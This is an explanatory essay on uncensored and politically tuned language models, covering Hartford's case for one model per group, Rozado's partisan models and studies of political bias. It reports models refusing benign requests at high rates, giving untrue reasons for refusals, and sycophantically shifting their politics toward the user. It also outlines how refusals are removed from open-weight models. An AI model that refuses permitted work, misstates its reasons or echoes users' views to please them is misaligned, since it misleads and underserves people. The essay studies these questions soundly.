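# Uncensored and ideologically tuned AI models, and the case for giving every group its own

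## What are uncensored and ideologically tuned models, and who makes them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT decline some requests and answer others in ways that reflect values their developers chose or introduced by accident. An uncensored model is a language model altered or trained to rarely decline requests. An ideologically tuned model is trained or instructed to answer from one political, religious or moral standpoint. Both began to appear within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly from hobbyists, small companies and academics. People easily confuse the two because many of their makers share the complaint that mainstream chatbots refuse too much and lean left. The difference between them comes from how developers make chatbots.

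### From base model to chatbot

A developer starts by training a neural network on an enormous quantity of web pages and other text, adjusting its parameters (billions of numbers, also known as weights) until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce four more quiz questions, since quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. David Rozado (2024) ran into this problem in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* when he gave political questionnaires to five base models. Even after he added wording that nudged them toward one of the permitted answers, 42 percent of their responses were unusable, compared with 11 percent for 24 chatbots.

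Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can talk to. The developer trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing an instruction with a good answer. This changes the model's parameters so that it responds to a question with an answer. Many developers add another round, in which people or other models rate the model's replies and the developer trains it to favor the kind that rate highly.

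During fine-tuning, a model learns to refuse requests the same way it learns everything else, by training on examples. Some of the examples pair a request with a polite refusal, and from these the model learns when to decline and how to word it. Eric Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* reprints one from the training data of WizardLM, an early open chatbot. The instruction is to play a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The answer is a refusal to help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage." A model trained on enough examples like this will refuse harmless word puzzles.

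In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 unsafe instructions with safe answers, most of them refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred of these examples, about 3 percent of the mix, were enough to make the models substantially safer with little loss of ability. With too many, the models also declined innocent requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" The problem has persisted. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a model that declined a harmless request for a translation.

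The values and limits that training gives a model, including what it refuses to do, go by the name of alignment.

### What a model inherits from ChatGPT

In early 2023, getting example answers from ChatGPT was much cheaper than having people write them, so makers of open chatbots collected ChatGPT's answers and fine-tuned their models on them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with data that included about 90,000 conversations users had posted on a sharing website. The resulting models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but very little of its knowledge.

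Models trained on ChatGPT's output picked up its refusals as well as its style. Vicuna, a chatbot trained on those shared conversations, declined to explain how to kill someone, and Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to guardrails it inherited from ChatGPT. Hartford compares the process to a big brother teaching a little brother. He thinks the new model also picks up ChatGPT's politics, which he describes as American, law-abiding, liberal and progressive.

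It is fairly well established that ChatGPT leaned left. For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), Rozado gave its January 2023 version 15 political orientation tests, which are questionnaires designed to place people on a political scale, and 14 classified it as left-leaning. His later study of 24 chatbots from many companies found the same tendency on most of its 11 tests. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) quotes Meta as saying of the leading models that "historically they have leaned left" on debated topics. How far they lean depends on the test. The Nolan Test, one of the 11, put most of the same 24 chatbots in the center, and this dependence on the test is the main point of *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026).

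Whether other models got their politics from ChatGPT is much less clear. Rozado suggests this as one possible explanation for why so many companies' chatbots have similar politics, but doubts it because all of them would have to have trained on a great deal of ChatGPT's text. *On the Inevitability* offers a rival explanation, that the usual goals of alignment overlap with left-liberal principles. Tests of the base models don't settle the question. The models scored near the center, but their answers were so incoherent that the scores looked like the result of random answering, and Rozado calls the finding inconclusive.

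Experiments now provide good evidence that a disposition can pass from one model to another without any refusals in the training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a model to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of a business goal, and another copy to avoid such risks. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only questions that both could answer correctly, and used the correct answers to fine-tune smaller models, some from other developers. None of this training text was about safety. The researchers then tested the smaller models in scenarios where a goal conflicted with human welfare. One student model, from the same developer as its teachers, avoided the harmful option 59 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 percent after learning from the reckless one.

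The effect was weaker when the teachers came from a second model family, and in one pairing it nearly vanished. The students also didn't consistently copy their teacher's willingness to comply with plainly harmful requests. And the trait was caution, which is very different from a political opinion. But if political leanings transfer in the same way, someone who removes every refusal from ChatGPT's answers and trains a model on the rest will still pass on ChatGPT's leanings.

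### Three ways to change the answer

A chatbot asked whether the law should allow abortion after twelve weeks may reply that it has no political opinions. Such replies were common in Rozado's 2024 tests, where GPT-4 failed to give a usable answer to about a third of the questions, mostly because it replied this way. A developer who dislikes that reply can do several things about it.

The developer can in principle remove refusals by leaving them out of the example answers and fine-tuning again, or by altering the finished parameters so that the model stops producing them. The chatbot will then answer the abortion question, but since it hasn't been trained to give a particular answer, its position comes from its earlier training. A model that learned from ChatGPT's answers in early 2023 would probably express support for abortion rights, as ChatGPT did when Rozado pressed it for an answer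 in his tests.

Hartford set out to delete "biased answers" along with the refusals. A reader commenting on his essay asked how he would recognize the biased ones, and whether he would just be adding his own bias. It's a good question, because refusals mostly use stock phrases that a simple filter can catch, while a slanted answer looks like any other.

A developer can also give a model a viewpoint by fine-tuning it on one side's answers and essays. A model trained on conservative examples argues that the law should protect the unborn child. Rozado made such a model, RightWingGPT, for less than $300 in computing costs. This training need not change which requests the model refuses, so a model that argues against abortion could still decline to write a crude insult.

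The cheapest option is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user writes anything. An example is "Answer as a Catholic who opposes abortion." The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and the operator can reverse the model's stance in the next conversation by telling it to answer as a campaigner for abortion rights instead. The documentation for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, one of Hartford's uncensored models, presents this control as the main selling point: "You set the system prompt. You decide the alignment." In its example, which is apolitical, the operator tells the model to write code only in the programming language Go, even when a user asks for Python.

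Developers can combine these changes, which is useful because a model with its refusals intact may refuse to take a partisan role, even if the system prompt calls for one.

### Refusing nothing and still leaning

The abortion case is an illustration, but *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) reports a real test. Ko compared two open models with versions that hobbyists had edited to remove refusals. Each model judged pairs of opposed statements about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, written in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. Ko scored the results from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's).

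The clearest case is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ko collected 27 answers from the original model to open questions about 1989, and 23 were refusals. The edited version refused no questions on any subject in the study. Removing refusals also changed the model's politics somewhat, moving its sovereignty scores toward Taipei by 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the language. But when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the edited model still favored yes, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. It also still used Beijing's official vocabulary for 1989 as its own.

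A four-sentence system prompt then moved the scores to between +0.93 and +0.97, which the edit had not done. The prompt stated the facts that the test covered, so this result measures how well the model follows instructions. It still shows that the lean was a default that a few lines of text could override.

The edit changed the scores of the second model, made by the American company Nvidia, by at most 0.06. Ko had expected a more dramatic result. In a trial run, the edited model switched from no to yes on whether Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic, which suggested that the refusals had been hiding a bias. The full study found that the edited model had become more likely to agree with statements from either side, and that the original had been close to undecided on the Taiwan question. Anyone who posts a single startling answer from an uncensored model as proof of its hidden politics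 could be making the same mistake.

The sample is small, with two pairs of heavily compressed models, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, chose what counted as the Taiwanese side. But the relevant finding, that a lean persisted even with zero refusals, doesn't depend on where the scale's zero point is set. It also fits Rozado's 2024 results. The share of unusable answers from the chatbots he tested ranged from under 1 percent (OpenHermes 2.5, a community fine-tune) to 33 percent (GPT-4), yet most of his tests gave similar diagnoses across the group.

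Trying to remove a model's political lean directly doesn't reliably make it neutral either. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes an attempt to find and remove the main partisan component inside a model. Some answers became neutral, but others kept a slant, in different directions. A sentence about Medicare for All, the proposal for universal public health insurance in the United States, still came out conservative, while one about repealing Obamacare came out left-leaning. One proposed explanation is that the lean is spread through the model's parameters, so removing a single component can't eliminate it.

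### Why open weights matter

How much an outsider can change a model depends on who holds its parameters. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's parameters on its own servers. A customer can write a system prompt, or pay to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service as Rozado did for RightWingGPT, but OpenAI can withdraw either option at any time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have all released such models, and they have already paid for the initial training, which is the expensive part. A hobbyist can afford the fine-tuning that remains. Hartford retrained a small version of WizardLM in a little over a day on rented computers.

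The developer can't withdraw uncensored models once they have been shared. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They came from at least 1,055 makers, most of whom had published just one. Other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed form, so copies remain in circulation even if the original is deleted. One repackager's account has since disappeared from the site, but copies of its 936 files remain elsewhere. About 41 percent of the models were a suitable size for laptops and home graphics cards, where no company sees what the user asks. The counts are approximate because a single AI model sorted the entries and no person checked its work.

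### The builders

The best-known builders disagree about what all this is for.

Hartford is an independent developer who makes the Dolphin models. He founded Cognitive Computations, now Quixi AI, which lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values. He wants every demographic and interest group to have its own model, and he intends his uncensored models as a blank base to which each group adds the values it prefers. He calls this composable alignment.

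Gab, a social network that Andrew Torba founded in 2016, has built chatbots for its largely right-wing users. Torba objects that mainstream chatbots have the wrong values, and he wants an AI with Christian and conservative ones. Gab's project does not include a Democratic or Muslim model.

Rozado, who teaches at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, built partisan models largely to warn against them. He wants AI systems to state what the evidence settles, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, and to take no side on contested questions of value like abortion, immigration quotas and the death penalty. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he repeats this position and worries that in the world Hartford hopes for, people who can choose a model that shares their politics may stop hearing from anyone who doesn't.

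## Why does Eric Hartford say every group deserves its own model?

Hartford wrote *Uncensored Models* mainly to explain how he had made his versions of WizardLM, and his case for making them fills only about a page. He first concedes that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and he thinks a popular chatbot on an open website should resist answering dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb or cook methamphetamine. He also notes that refusals protect the company from legal, political and publicity trouble. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

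Hartford wants alternatives to ChatGPT that people can run on their own computers. He isn't asking OpenAI to uncensor ChatGPT itself. He gives four arguments for these alternatives, but only one is really about groups. The other three concern refusals, ownership and engineering, and they sometimes conflict with that one.

### No single correct alignment

Hartford argues that American popular culture isn't the only culture, and that every country has its own factions. He thinks there is no "one true correct alignment," and that even if there were, it wouldn't have to be OpenAI's. He concludes that every "demographic and interest group" deserves its own model, including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims, and that composable alignment is the only way forward.

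Hartford's premise that no set of values suits everyone is hard to dispute for questions such as abortion, but it doesn't follow that every group should have its own model. Separate models are only one way to avoid giving everyone the same values. A single model could set out the main positions on abortion and let the reader choose, or it could adopt the values of whoever is using it. Researchers call the problem of serving people with different values pluralistic alignment. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) starts from the observation that values vary within groups, and even within one person, as well as between groups.

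It is technically feasible for one model to adapt to different users, at least for simple judgments. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a person's judgments from a short description of their values. For the item "Choosing not to get a vaccine," the same model gave a 92 percent probability of the answer "moral" for someone with a strong belief in individual liberty, and a 94 percent probability of "immoral" for someone who put the collective good first.

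A defender of Hartford can reply that whoever runs the adaptable model decides how far it adapts. Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* takes this view, describing all alignment as control over content and objecting that the friendlier word hides the companies' growing power. A reader's comment under the essay *Public facing censorship is safety theater* also guesses that tens or even hundreds of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians distrust the limits set by big technology companies because they see a left-wing bias in them. The number is rhetorical, as the commenter half admits, but a conservative setting from OpenAI won't reassure someone who distrusts OpenAI. I think this is a good reason to want several independent makers of models, but not yet a reason to want one model per group.

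### Who speaks for the group?

Someone has to write the example answers for the Christian model, and Christians disagree about divorce, contraception and the death penalty. A Catholic bishop and a Baptist pastor would write different answers, and whoever wrote them would be speaking for both. Open weights soften this objection, since the Baptists can retrain the bishop's model. But liberal Baptists can then retrain the Baptists' model, and this splitting has no natural end until each person has their own model, at which point the argument is no longer about groups.

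Sorensen and Mishra's study also gives some evidence on whether demographic groups are the right unit. It used sets of ratings in which people judged, for example, whether a comment was hate speech or a chatbot's reply was toxic. A language model read some of each person's ratings and wrote a short profile of values that might explain them. The researchers then picked a handful of profiles, assigned each person to the one that fitted best, and checked how well it predicted that person's other ratings.

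These clusters predicted judgments better than the best single demographic grouping. Two clusters beat grouping people by country on toxicity, four beat grouping them by religiosity on hate speech, and four beat grouping them by self-described ideology on American political questions. The toxicity clusters had almost the same demographic makeup in every category the researchers had. They differed in how much offensive language their members tolerated and how sensitive those members were to possible harm.

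The result is weaker for politics than it sounds. One of the political clusters consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, so the method had largely grouped people by ideology. The model predicted political opinions better from a person's full demographic details, including political affiliation, than from their value profile. A language model had also guessed the values from past ratings, since nobody had asked the raters what they valued.

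"Republicans" therefore looks like a reasonable group to have its own model for political questions. "Every demographic" looks much less reasonable, because outside politics even a full set of demographic details added little to the predictions. Hate speech is also a problem for any scheme with a few large groups, because people's judgments about it were hard to sort into clusters of any kind. Sorensen and colleagues add a moral argument that I find persuasive. People don't choose where they are born, but they can to some extent choose their values, so it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse than by a category they didn't choose.

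### Refusals and legitimate work

Hartford also complains that alignment interferes with lawful uses. His examples include erotic role-play, asking out of curiosity how a bomb works, and writing a novel whose villains rape and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*.

How often models still refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the request and the model. On XSTest, an older test of innocent questions that sound dangerous, the models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests, they refused between 15 and 45 percent. Some apparent refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On another hard set, a filter blocked 17.4 percent of the requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself declined another 6.2 percent. Someone who runs a model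 at home has no such filter unless they install one.

Biologists have more reason to complain, since in *RefusalBench* (2026) Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97 percent of biology research prompts, including 92 percent of those in the benign category. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1 percent of the full set. The benign figure comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and the low rates depended on how the prompts were framed. A different framing raised Mistral's rate to 36 percent and raised the rate for Amazon's Nova Pro from under 1 percent to 87 percent. Still, a biologist who keeps running into refusals can often switch to another company's ordinary model.

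The same unevenness shows up with political writing. SpeechMap, an open project that asks models to compose contentious speech, found that xAI's Grok 4.20 complied with 98 percent of requests when it reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 36 percent with reasoning and 29 percent without. Another xAI model did the grading, which raises a concern about bias, but the previous judge, from OpenAI, had also scored Sonnet low, at 41 and 35 percent. Still, a comparison by The Future of Free Speech that included GPT-5 and Grok 4 reported that refusals to generate controversial content had declined since 2024.

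The finding that helps Hartford most is that AI models can subject people in a free country to another country's censorship. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten leading models by requesting flyers and poems criticizing governments and their leaders. The models refused 14 percent of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent of those about countries that restrict it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a protest flyer against the king of Thailand and mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although the researchers sent their requests from Australia. The Board can't tell whether companies intended this or the models learned it from their training text.

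None of this measures how often a model refuses to write a murder scene or an erotic one, so Hartford's main examples remain untested here. Even if he is right about all of them, they support fewer refusals but not giving models a group's values, because a novelist who needs a model to write a villain can use any model that will do it, whether or not it is Christian or Republican.

It is also hard to reconcile with his concession that ChatGPT shouldn't answer the curious person's question about bombs. To the objection that a bomber would type the same words, Hartford replies that curiosity and knowledge are legal, and that knowing how to build a bomb is "completely different" from building one. If that were enough, ChatGPT should answer too. The difference must be ease of access, since a website reaches everyone and a downloaded model takes some effort. That effort is now small, because many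 uncensored models will run on a laptop.

### "It's my computer"

Hartford thinks an AI on his own machine should answer whenever he asks it to. "I do not want it arguing with me," he writes. He points out that "my toaster toasts when I want," and says much the same of his car, his lighter and his knife.

The two refusals he reprints, from WizardLM's training data and ChatGPT, both include a lecture on ethics, as many models' refusals still do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares the reasons models give for refusing. GPT-4o and two older Llama models mostly gave none. Most of the newer models gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92 percent of the time. The reasons aren't always true. The Oversight Board saw models refuse to write a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, and then write the same flyer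 about Donald Trump or King Charles.

Hartford's comparison with household tools works best for the toaster, which can hardly hurt anyone except its owner. Knives and lighters can hurt other people, and owning one doesn't entitle the owner to use it however they like. Hartford agrees, and he ends the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for whatever they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife.

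So the disagreement is about whether punishment after the fact is enough. For knives it mostly is, because one person with a knife can do only so much damage and the police have a fair chance of catching them. For cars, states also test drivers and set vehicle standards. I think the right comparison depends on what the model can do. A model that writes rude limericks poses about as little risk as a toaster. But Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested modified models for harms that include election disinformation and criminal instruction, where the victims are other people and may never learn who was responsible. Hartford's "it's my computer" argument also covers only what he does on his own machine, not his publishing of models for strangers to download.

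The argument about groups also conflicts with Hartford's objection to models that argue with their owners. Suppose a Muslim user installs a model with Muslim values and asks which wine goes with lamb. If the model declines, it does what Hartford objects to, but if it recommends a Rioja, the group's values have little effect on the answer.

Hartford could reasonably answer that the owner picked those values and can change them with a new system prompt, and that a refusal you chose differs from one OpenAI chose for you. But that answer puts the owner in charge, and the group only supplies a starting point. It also assumes that the owner and the user are the same person. When a church installs a model on its office computers, or a parent puts one on a child's laptop, the ownership argument favors the church or the parent, and the person typing still gets a model that refuses requests.

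### Does composable alignment need a blank start?

Hartford's last argument is about engineering. He says that composable alignment needs a base to build on, so "one must start with an unaligned instruct model," meaning one that follows instructions but has no built-in values or refusals.

The "must" is too strong, because new values can evidently be added on top of old ones, at least for political opinions. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a chat model that OpenAI had already aligned, into versions that gave left-leaning and right-leaning answers. Ko overrode Qwen's lean on Taiwan with four sentences in a system prompt.

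A weaker version of the claim holds. Old refusals can get in the way of new values, as when a model refuses to play a partisan. There is also evidence that the usual training makes models harder to steer. Sorensen found that current methods of teaching a model to follow instructions reduce its ability to match varied subjective judgments. Base models were better at this but less usable, because they followed instructions poorly.

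This gives Hartford only limited support, because the damage in Sorensen's experiments came from instruction training in general, which Hartford's "unaligned instruct model" has also been through. Deleting the refusals from the example answers wouldn't undo that damage. To address it, Sorensen trained models on more than 40 datasets in which the model has to work out from examples what sort of answer a given person or source would produce. This improved both steering and instruction-following without requiring a model free of values.

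Hartford's starting point, on which every group is supposed to build, also probably isn't blank. One reader asked whether he would just be adding his own bias. If he deletes an answer as too progressive and keeps one that a socialist would call too conservative, the Democrats' model and the Republicans' model will both reflect his judgment. He did publish his filtered data, so a suspicious group can look through it and redo the filtering, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT's training examples. But this is an argument for openness, and an open model with declared values would serve that group just as well as one that its maker calls unaligned.

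### Users' values within OpenAI's limits

In 2023 Hartford called OpenAI's alignment a black box. The Model Spec that OpenAI released on October 29, 2026 makes much of ChatGPT's intended behavior adjustable. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes this version as reorganized around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent.

OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the default is to approach questions objectively, but users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. A Republican may therefore ask ChatGPT for a Republican answer on immigration, but ChatGPT isn't supposed to give one just because the user seems to be a Republican.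 This answers much of Hartford's first argument without giving any group its own model.

OpenAI's stated reason for deferring to users is also similar to Hartford's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The new Spec also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

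Academic work by Sorensen and Mishra's group suggests a more detailed way for users to make such choices. People could write their own value profiles, perhaps with the help of an interview, or correct the profile that a model has inferred. Because a profile is a few lines of plain English, its owner can see and change the system's assumptions. The group also suggests sorting people into shared clusters to avoid too much personalization. The proposal covers how to represent people's values, but not which of those values a model should decline to act on.

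OpenAI itself decides how far a user's values can shape its models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the text with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases, which makes it difficult to tell how far a user's values can go. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

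Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's stated purpose for its top-level rules, which no user can override, now puts more emphasis on protecting private information and obeying applicable laws. Deferring to the law is one way to let society, rather than a company, set the limits. Whether that is an improvement depends on the law, as the flyer about the Thai king shows. OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance, but the company will decide what to do with the replies. A group that runs its own open-weight model can change the limits without asking, and can even remove those that everyone else has good reason to want.

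## What did Rozado's left-wing, right-wing and depolarizing models show?

Giving a model a political viewpoint turned out to be easy. Rozado had found that ChatGPT leaned left, and in early 2023 he set out to build a model that leaned right.

### The first RightWingGPT

Rozado started with Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, and fine-tuned it on right-leaning answers, some of them inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. His brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, lists 354 answers to questions from political orientation tests and 224 longer answers to political questions. His own account, reproduced in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, lists 489 longer answers, and it is unclear why the figures differ. Another OpenAI model then reworded the examples to bring the total to 5,282. Even on the higher count, about five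 in six examples were machine-made variations.

Rozado chose the right-wing model's opinions by aiming for the corner of the usual two-axis political chart opposite the one where ChatGPT's answers fell. According to his description, quoted in the blog post *RightWingGPT*, the model would favor traditional families, low taxes, a strong and active military, and giving up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. Many conservatives, such as those who want fewer foreign wars, would reject some of these positions. The few people Rozado let try the model agreed that it leaned right, but that doesn't mean it represented their own views.

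RightWingGPT consistently preferred right-of-center answers on political tests that Rozado had kept out of the training data. These tests were fairly easy, because political quizzes contain much the same questions and hundreds of the training examples were quiz answers.

### Three models and a website

For his 2024 study, Rozado built three models from gpt-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI chat model, and this time he used mostly published writing from each side. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

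| Model | Main sources | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | the Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

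Rozado also trained all three models on answers that gpt-3.5-turbo had written from the relevant standpoint at his request. This was the same model he was fine-tuning, so it could already produce right-wing arguments when prompted, and fine-tuning made that its default. Training the left and right models cost about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*, compared with under $300 for the first RightWingGPT.

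Rozado then gave the three models the same 11 political orientation tests he had given to ordinary chatbots. LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right by a similar amount, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the center.

The third model began when McIntosh, a political philosopher who runs the Institute for Cultural Evolution, read about the first RightWingGPT and proposed that he and Rozado build something to reduce polarization. He told Fox News that they wanted to stop chatbots from "polarizing America further as social media has done." Their website shows all three models' answers to every question. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh say that seeing the answers together should make people less inclined to vilify the other side. McIntosh later reported in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT* that the depolarizing answer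 had moved to GPT-4o, so Rozado's test scores are for an older model than the one visitors have used since.

### Four ways to measure a lean

Political tests make a model pick from fixed answers, which users rarely ask it to do. In his 2025 study, Rozado therefore compared 20 chat models, six base models and his left-wing and right-wing models in four ways.

The first method compares vocabulary. Rozado searched US congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022 for the two-word phrases that most distinguished the parties. He kept 1,000 for the Democrats, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage," and 1,000 for the Republicans, such as "southern border" and "tax increases." Each model then wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. Rozado calculated how far the model's use of these phrases was from each party's and subtracted the Republican distance from the Democratic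 one, so a negative score means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

In the second method, GPT-4o-mini classified each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. In the third, it classified each comment on a public figure as positive, neutral or negative. The fourth method used three of the old political tests, ten times each. Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them.

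All 20 chat models leaned left. The base models also leaned slightly left on the three methods that don't use questionnaires, but their incoherence makes this result as uncertain as the 2024 result.

RightWingGPT's recommendations were mostly right-leaning, but it used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that phrases like "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than phrases like "balanced budget." If so, the vocabulary method makes every model look more Democratic than it is. He checked the method on a million news articles, and its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with outside ratings of 48 outlets' politics. This shows that the method puts outlets in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show where neutral is.

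In the ranking of 20 chat models from least to most biased, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, a community fine-tune of a model from the French company Mistral, came 18th. Only two models, both Google Geminis, leaned further left. Mistral's own chat version came seventh. This suggests that community tuning can leave a model leaning further left than the company's version, so independent developers may not remove political bias.

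The gap between the two Mixtrals doesn't prove that community tuning usually has this effect. Two versions of Google's Gemma, which differ mainly in size, came first and 16th, a wider gap. Zephyr, which Hugging Face built on a smaller Mistral model, came fifth. Rozado didn't investigate why Nous Hermes scored as it did. It is also a general-purpose model, so its score doesn't show how well a developer trying to remove the bias would do.

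### Does a political test measure anything in a model?

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues argue that political tests are not a valid way to find a model's preferences, because models can give different answers to the same or similar questions and because making them choose from a list is artificial. Rozado replies that his results were consistent. He gave each test ten times, with random changes to the text around the questions, and the scores typically varied by about 8 percent. Models from many different companies also leaned left. He accepts that the fixed answer choices are a problem, and his 2025 study addresses it well, because the models still leaned left when they wrote freely.

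So the tests do measure something stable, but it is harder to know what a score means, especially one near the center. A model can score there by being moderate about everything or by giving left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. An overall lean can also hide exceptions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that is liberal on average may still be conservative on climate change.

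Newer tests still find political leanings, but their methods have problems too. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented arguments from both sides. A critic objects in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* that the Post limited answers to 30 words of ninth-grade English, a limit almost no user sets. The objection is fair, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested leading chatbots on statements from the quizzes that match voters with candidates. They concluded that the chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

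OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a more realistic test, which uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with varying political slants, and scores the answers for five kinds of bias. The obvious weakness is that OpenAI is grading its own models, a problem that asking the public avoids. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. The Democrats' agreement is stronger evidence because they had less reason to complain.

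### A model that changes sides

All these tests measure how a model answers when it has no information about the user. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt includes the user's politics. They gave 21 models 56 pairs of opposed statements about Brazilian politics, and the models rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to +2. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −4 (fully left) to +4 (fully right). They then repeated the test with one added sentence saying that the user identified with the left or the right.

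With no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored left of center. All 21 shifted toward the user's side once they had the extra sentence, and most crossed from left to right for a right-wing user. The shifts were often larger than the initial differences between models. They were biggest on the economy and security, and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions.

Most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a similar finding by Törnberg and Schimmel. Soares and colleagues are cautious about this difference and about the left-leaning starting point, because language models wrote the statements and may have worded one side's statements more persuasively. Their test also used fixed answers, so Röttger's objection applies to it.

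Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. The usual explanation is that the people who rate answers during training prefer agreeable ones, so the model learns to agree.

Rozado argues that partisan models will lead people into echo chambers. He wants AI systems to stay neutral on contested values and to offer sources and legitimate views from several sides. He also doesn't want every model to lean the same way, because society would then have fewer viewpoints to draw on. But the Brazilian results suggest that people may hear their own opinions back from an ordinary model just by mentioning their politics. A RightWingGPT that held its position would expose a socialist to more disagreement than an ordinary model that adapted to the user's views.

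Rozado's fear is about people, though, and Soares and colleagues measured only what models write.

### Do people end up in echo chambers?

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants consistently chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them, and they saw the agreeable bots as unbiased. Brief conversations with these bots made their views more extreme and more certain. This is the best experimental support for Rozado's fear, but participants could choose only between bots that agreed and bots that disagreed, with no balanced option. The researchers had also made the bots agreeable on purpose. Conlon and Schwardmann point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that standard models in the same research had no effect on people's attitudes.

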